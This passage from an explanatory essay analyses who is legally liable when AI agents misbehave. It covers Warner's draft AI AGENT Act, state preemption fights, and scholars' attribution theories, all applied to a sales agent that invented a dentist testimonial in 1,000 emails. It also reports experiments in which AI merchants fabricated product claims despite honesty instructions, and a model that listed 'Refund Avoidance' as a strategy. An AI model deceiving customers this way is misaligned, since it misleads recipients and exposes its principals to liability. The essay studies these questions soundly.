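Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the federal bill to let people send AI agents of their choice to shop, post and manage accounts on large online platforms, and to stop those platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. Tech Policy Press describes his proposal as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. Warner published it for discussion on June 29, 2026, and on July 21, as the only listed sponsor, he introduced the formal version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 5051.

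The June text, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to act on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A company offering such an agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. A certified company would be presumed to comply unless the FTC showed otherwise. The FTC could also remove a company from the register if its agents broke the rules.

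Most of those rules protect the user. The agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep records of what it does, and it may not use the user's data for advertising. It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The text does not expressly limit this duty to users, so a recipient of spam might argue that it protects them too. No contract or terms of service could waive any of these rules.

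The Utah and California statutes don't attribute an agent's conduct to anyone, but the draft treats a "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent as the provider's own. It also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the rules. The FTC would treat violations as breaches of one of its rules, which can lead to civil penalties.

If the scheduling company's agent worked through an email service large enough to count as a covered platform, inventing the dentist would probably break the draft's rules, because it exposed the company to legal trouble that the owner never wanted. Under the draft, the injured party would be the company, not the clinics that were lied to. Because the draft counts one violation per affected user, the 1,000 emails might amount to a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $53,088 at the current rate, compared with about $53 million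 under CAN-SPAM. The clinics also could not use the draft's complaint procedure, which is open only to users, platforms and the agents themselves.

If the owner ran the agent without an outside provider, the draft would treat the owner as both user and provider, so the owner would mostly owe its protections to themselves. A platform could still cut off an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, which is the draft's most direct help for recipients.

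The draft leaves the wider question of mistakes to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), S. 5051 itself does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The bill was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

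Existing federal guidance does not fill the gap, but *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) overstates a finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, when it reports that the Service confirmed in July that no federal guidance specifically addresses AI agents. The Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) is about hacking and military uses, and its February version quotes the remark from a Defense Department information centre.

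On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the National Security Agency and agencies in four allied countries published joint advice on adopting AI agents. It calls for human oversight, logs and giving an agent no more access than it needs. The advice is about security, not marketing, but the Sacramento clinic's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful business does. An owner who typed two words and handed over the company's email password did less than the advice recommends.

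### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Warner's draft would displace state law only where the two are inconsistent, so the Utah and California rules would probably remain in force. CAN-SPAM is also unlikely to displace them, because they aren't specific to email. The FTC's proposed policy statement warns developers about altering their systems to comply with state AI laws, but these two rules don't require developers to change a model's answers.

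Other federal proposals go further and would limit state laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a Republican attempt in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would override some state laws for three years.

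The federal draft targets state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If so, it might pre-empt AB 316 where the defendant "developed" the AI, but it seems less likely to protect a business that only used an agent. Utah's rule also seems less likely to be pre-empted, because it is part of consumer protection law and does not regulate how AI models are built. Much would depend on whether the final wording exempted general consumer and injury law.

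Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

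If Congress overrode both statutes, a business could again argue in Utah and California that its agent acted alone. The business would still have to persuade a court, and the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool would not help its case.

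## Scholars' proposals for attributing an agent's acts

Laws in Utah and California stop a business from blaming its AI agent, but they do not settle who is legally responsible for what the agent did. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide, none of which is law yet. Most of these scholars wrote about other harms, such as defamation or robot accidents, so we can only infer how their proposals would apply to the scheduling company's 1,000 emails or the Sacramento clinic that paid $600 because of the invented dentist.

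### Objective standards instead of intent

Many laws depend on what a defendant knew or meant, and an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape such laws by using software. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires a human to have acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, the people who design or use AI would instead have to take reasonable care. Stricter rules would stay as they are.

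Ayres and Balkin's approach would change the dispute over the misleading subject line. CAN-SPAM requires actual or implied knowledge, and the owner never saw the line. Under their approach, a court would instead ask whether a reasonable business would let an agent email 1,000 clinics without reading a draft. A reasonable business probably would not, so the scheduling company would be liable. The approach would also help a state attorney general, who must now prove knowledge to win money even over the missing postal address.

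The developer and the host would also have duties. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to choose training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output and keep updating the system. A warning that the agent sometimes makes things up would not excuse a poor design. A host that should know a program may cause harm would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. The clinic could therefore claim its $600 from whichever of the three had been careless, but it would probably get nothing if all three had taken reasonable care.

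Ayres and Balkin expect the user's duty to shrink as models improve, because at some point people will be able to rely on what a model writes. The experiments on selling agents suggest that, as of late 2026, people could not yet rely on the agents' product claims.

Scholars who would drop tests of actual knowledge argue that such tests exist to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some understanding of their threatening nature, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speech. Software feels no such fear, but the owner who pays the penalty is human and might give up a useful tool to avoid the risk. That loss seems acceptable for advertising, where the owner can easily read a draft, but it would be greater for an agent that handles thousands of different conversations.

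Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept of intent but define it by how a system behaves. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional, and would then attribute the conduct to people or companies. The conduct of an agent that lists "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, might well count as intentional. This approach could increase the damages for a careless owner's mistake. If the agent had phoned the clinics' mobiles and a court attributed its intent to the company, the company might owe triple damages for willful calls that the owner knew nothing about.

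Contract law already disregards what the person behind an agent knew. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, alongside the federal E-SIGN Act, 49 states have adopted a model law that recognises programs acting "without review or action by an individual".

### The agent as an employee

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White argue that the law could eventually treat software as a legal person. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior considers personhood premature but would treat an AI system like an employee. Whoever controls the system would be strictly liable for its wrongs, however carefully they had chosen and trained it.

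The scheduling company would then owe the clinic $600 even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. Employers are often not liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs, but they are liable if the employee was trying to serve them. In Lior's view, an AI agent is always trying to serve the company that uses it. The danger is that it will go too far, for example by inventing a dentist to win a sale. An AI agent is also at work whenever it is switched on, so it can't be off duty, as a salesman is when he causes a crash on a personal errand.

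Yao (2026) makes more allowance for an agent that departs from its job. The paper separates ordinary tool use and joint planning from "autonomous drift", in which the agent takes a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. For drift, Yao draws on strict product liability and on the rule about "frolic and detour", under which an employer is liable for an employee's minor detours but not for larger departures, or frolics. If a court called the fake testimonial a frolic, the scheduling company would presumably avoid liability and the product's maker would pay. That result is hard to justify when the lie promoted the company's own software, but it makes more sense when an agent that its owner set up only to manage appointments starts emailing strangers.

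Lior's approach also requires a court to identify the employer, by looking for whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent. Lior accepts that there may be more than one. In one of Lior's examples, a shopping centre's guard robot runs over an infant. The shopping centre is liable because it chose the patrol route and could watch the robot, but the robot's designer shares liability if it knew of the fault and did not update the software. Similarly, the scheduling company set the agent's goal, while the agent service could change how the agent pursued it. Both would be liable for the full $600, so the clinic could collect from either and leave them to divide the cost. Lior would decide each case on its facts, which is flexible but makes it hard for a small business to know what it needs to insure.

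The owner may also have less control than it seems. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes published rules that rank the platform's instructions to a model first, the developer's second and the user's third. If the agent service had told its agents to get as many replies as possible, that instruction would outrank the owner's instructions about honesty. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks the tools to deal with such hidden principals, but proposes adapting it rather than abandoning it.

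A more basic objection is that nobody can sue the agent. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a court would therefore have to be able to call the AI agent's own behaviour tortious.

Personhood would solve that problem in theory, because a legal person can be sued and own property, as Chopra and White explain in an earlier paper. But an agent with no money could not repay the clinic. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace, and that calling the software a person would not supply such a human.

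Lior answers that the comparison with an employee need not be exact, because its purpose is to make the human or company behind the agent strictly liable. That is a reasonable aim for a legislature, but a court bound by existing rules on vicarious liability would find it harder to adopt.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the comparison could also backfire, because the more the law treats software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what their agents do. PawLogic already stressed its agents' independence in its publicity.

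### Pay, supervision and punishment

Kolt uses agency law and economics mainly to explain why delegating work to software goes wrong. The agent had information about the emails that the owner lacked, and the instruction to "find customers" did not specify how far its authority went. Employers manage similar problems with human staff through pay, supervision and punishment, but Kolt argues that all three work poorly on AI agents.

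Software seeks income for itself only if someone designs it to. An agent designed this way has a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem agency law exists to prevent. iLands came close to creating such agents by making them earn tokens to keep running. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus cannot fix. Later experiments complicate that point, since models also told customers things they had shown they could recognize as false.

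Agents are hard to supervise because they work too quickly, and on too large a scale, for people to check everything cheaply. A second AI could do the checking, but it may have the same weaknesses. Punishing an agent comes too late and does not deter it, because software does not fear fines, prison or disgrace. The owner could switch the agent off, but doing so the next morning would be too late to stop any of the 1,000 emails.

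Kolt may be too pessimistic about penalties, since penalties based on complaints reduced fabrication in the simulated marketplace. A host could build such feedback into its service, but a court fine paid by the owner would not affect the agent in the same way.

To decide who pays, Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Kolt would not rely mainly on blame, because every company in the chain can point to the agent's autonomy, or on control alone, because a business could then avoid liability by controlling the agent less. The agent service would probably pay most of the $600, because it can redesign the agent and is likely to have more money than its customer. The scheduling company could still be liable for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly. Kolt does not provide a formula for dividing the cost, and a court that gave too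 much weight to resources might make a rich model developer pay for a harm it could barely influence.

A policy brief from the European think tank interface proposes a scale with five levels of autonomy. The user would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers and providers would bear more at higher levels. An agent that emails strangers without approval belongs near the top, so the scheduling company would pay relatively little. But the company could then reduce its liability by turning off a setting that required approval for each email, which is the incentive Kolt warns about.

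### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent AI agents from writing unlawful emails in the first place. They want the law to place duties directly on agents, without giving them any rights, and to require that agents be designed to obey those duties even when their users want otherwise. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when they can get away with it. Developers would not have to translate each statute into code, because current models can read and reason about legal texts.

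A law-following agent told to "find customers" might ask the owner for a postal address and a genuine testimonial, add an unsubscribe link, and leave out the German clinics because they had not consented, so nobody would be liable.

If the agent invented the dentist anyway, liability would depend on which duties a legislature had adopted. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, a company that makes an agent available to others might be strictly liable if the agent breaks the law, and a user might be liable only for knowingly using an agent that doesn't follow the law. Under that combination, the agent service would pay the clinic, the model developer would also pay if it had been careless, and the owner would probably pay nothing.

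They also suggest extending negligence to purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully, which would remove an obstacle to the clinic's claim for $600. Civil penalties could apply even without harm, so they would cover the emails that other clinics deleted unread.

The proposal fits marketing law only partly. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest in government, and they are unsure when private agents should have to meet the same standard. They also consider core criminal law and basic tort law much more important than niche rules. Fraud is part of that core, but CAN-SPAM's postal address requirement is a niche rule. An agent built on these priorities might therefore refuse to invent a dentist but still leave out the address.

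Developers also may not be able to build such agents reliably. In the marketplace experiment, instructions to be honest did not reliably stop the AI merchants from inventing features. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical limits and whether existing law offers models for an entity that has duties but is not a full legal person. A duty on developers would give them a reason to make agents more reliable, but somebody would still have to pay for the failures.

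### Who can prevent each fault most cheaply

Another approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous, places liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI supply chains. It adds that if several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. Which party is cheapest depends on what went wrong with the email:

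| Fault | Business using the agent | Company running the agent | Model developer | Email carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented testimonial | Knows its real customers, but has to read the draft | Can block customer stories that the business has not uploaded | Can train and test against invention, but does not know who the customers are | Usually cannot tell |
| Missing unsubscribe link | Can add one to its own emails | Can add one to every email automatically | Can train the model to add one, less reliably | Can detect many missing links |
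| Duplicate emails from many agents | Usually sees only its own agent's emails | Can check each recipient against a shared contact list | Usually cannot see who else has written to the recipient | Can limit or block them |

The owner has the information needed to recognize that the dentist was invented. The agent sent the same testimonial to every clinic, so the owner could have caught it by spending 30 seconds reading one draft. If the agent had written a different email to each of the 1,000 clinics, reading them all would have taken more than eight hours. In that case, the service's filter on customer stories would be a better first check, and the owner would vouch for any story it uploaded.

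The unsubscribe link is a simpler case. If a service has 5,000 customers and each spends ten minutes setting up a compliant footer, they spend about 833 hours in total. An engineer at the service might build one for all of them in a week, though each customer would still have to supply its correct postal address.

No single user can prevent a flood of emails like the one that reached Jeff Sebo, because each user's agent may have sent only one polite message. PawLogic could see the whole pattern. A carrier can also stop emails that come from several hosts, but it may block honest mail too.

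Even the party that can prevent harm most cheaply may not do so if others bear the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by having each business bear only a fraction of the social cost of its agent's failures. That fraction approaches zero when enforcement is weak or the harm is spread thinly. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 different emails with invented testimonials, and one clinic wastes $600 as a result. Reading them all before they were sent would cost the owner $167 in time and prevent the loss. Society gains from the check, but the owner gains only if it expects to bear more than about 28% of the loss. An owner that expects to pay 10%, or $60, will let the emails go out unread.

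The recipient might also prevent some of the harm. A clinic's AI agent could look up the Denver dentist before recommending the software. Recent work on AI agents and consumer law often concerns such buying agents, not the ones that sell. *Consumer Agents* (2026) suggests that some of them should owe their users a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* points out that the rules against false advertising assume that a person deliberates at some point in the purchase. If software read the email and bought the product, a court would have to decide whom the invented dentist had misled. Excusing the seller on that ground would be a mistake, because the seller can avoid inventing a dentist more easily than every recipient can check the claim.

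### The case against charging either side

Making model developers liable would burden tools that have many honest uses. The same model may write sales emails, novels and training exercises about fictional dentists, and its developer cannot tell from the text which customers are real. The developer might respond by raising prices or making the model refuse all requests for testimonials. Ferguson's requirement that a toolmaker know, or have reason to know, of the unlawful use would avoid much of this burden but would leave some victims without a claim against the developer.

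Kolt warns that because agency law expects more care from a specialist than from a generalist, applying the same rule to AI could discourage large developers from building specialised agents. Smaller companies with fewer resources might then build the sales agents less safely. These objections apply much less to a company that runs an agent designed for cold email, since it knows what its customers will use the agent for and can add the footer and the testimonial filter itself.

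Charging the deployer has the opposite problem, because the owner of the scheduling company cannot examine the model's training or run thousands of safety tests. Even outside experts, according to Kolt, have only limited information about how leading companies design and test their systems. The owner therefore can't reasonably be expected to predict every failure, but can be expected to read at least some of the emails the agent sends.

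The owner may also be unable to pay. If the company has $10,000 and its owner is not personally liable, a $25,000 judgment and a $53 million judgment would both take everything the company has. The larger judgment adds no deterrence or compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this problem as one reason not to rely only on penalties after the event.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would therefore put more of the risk on the agent's provider. The provider would be liable for actions outside the user's authorisation and for ignoring rate limits. The account holder would be liable mainly for deliberate misuse, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. Providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. The Sacramento clinic could then recover its $600 even if the scheduling company had closed.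 The clinics that deleted the email would have almost nothing to claim. At 15 seconds each and $20 an hour, each would have lost about eight cents, and all 1,000 together about $83.
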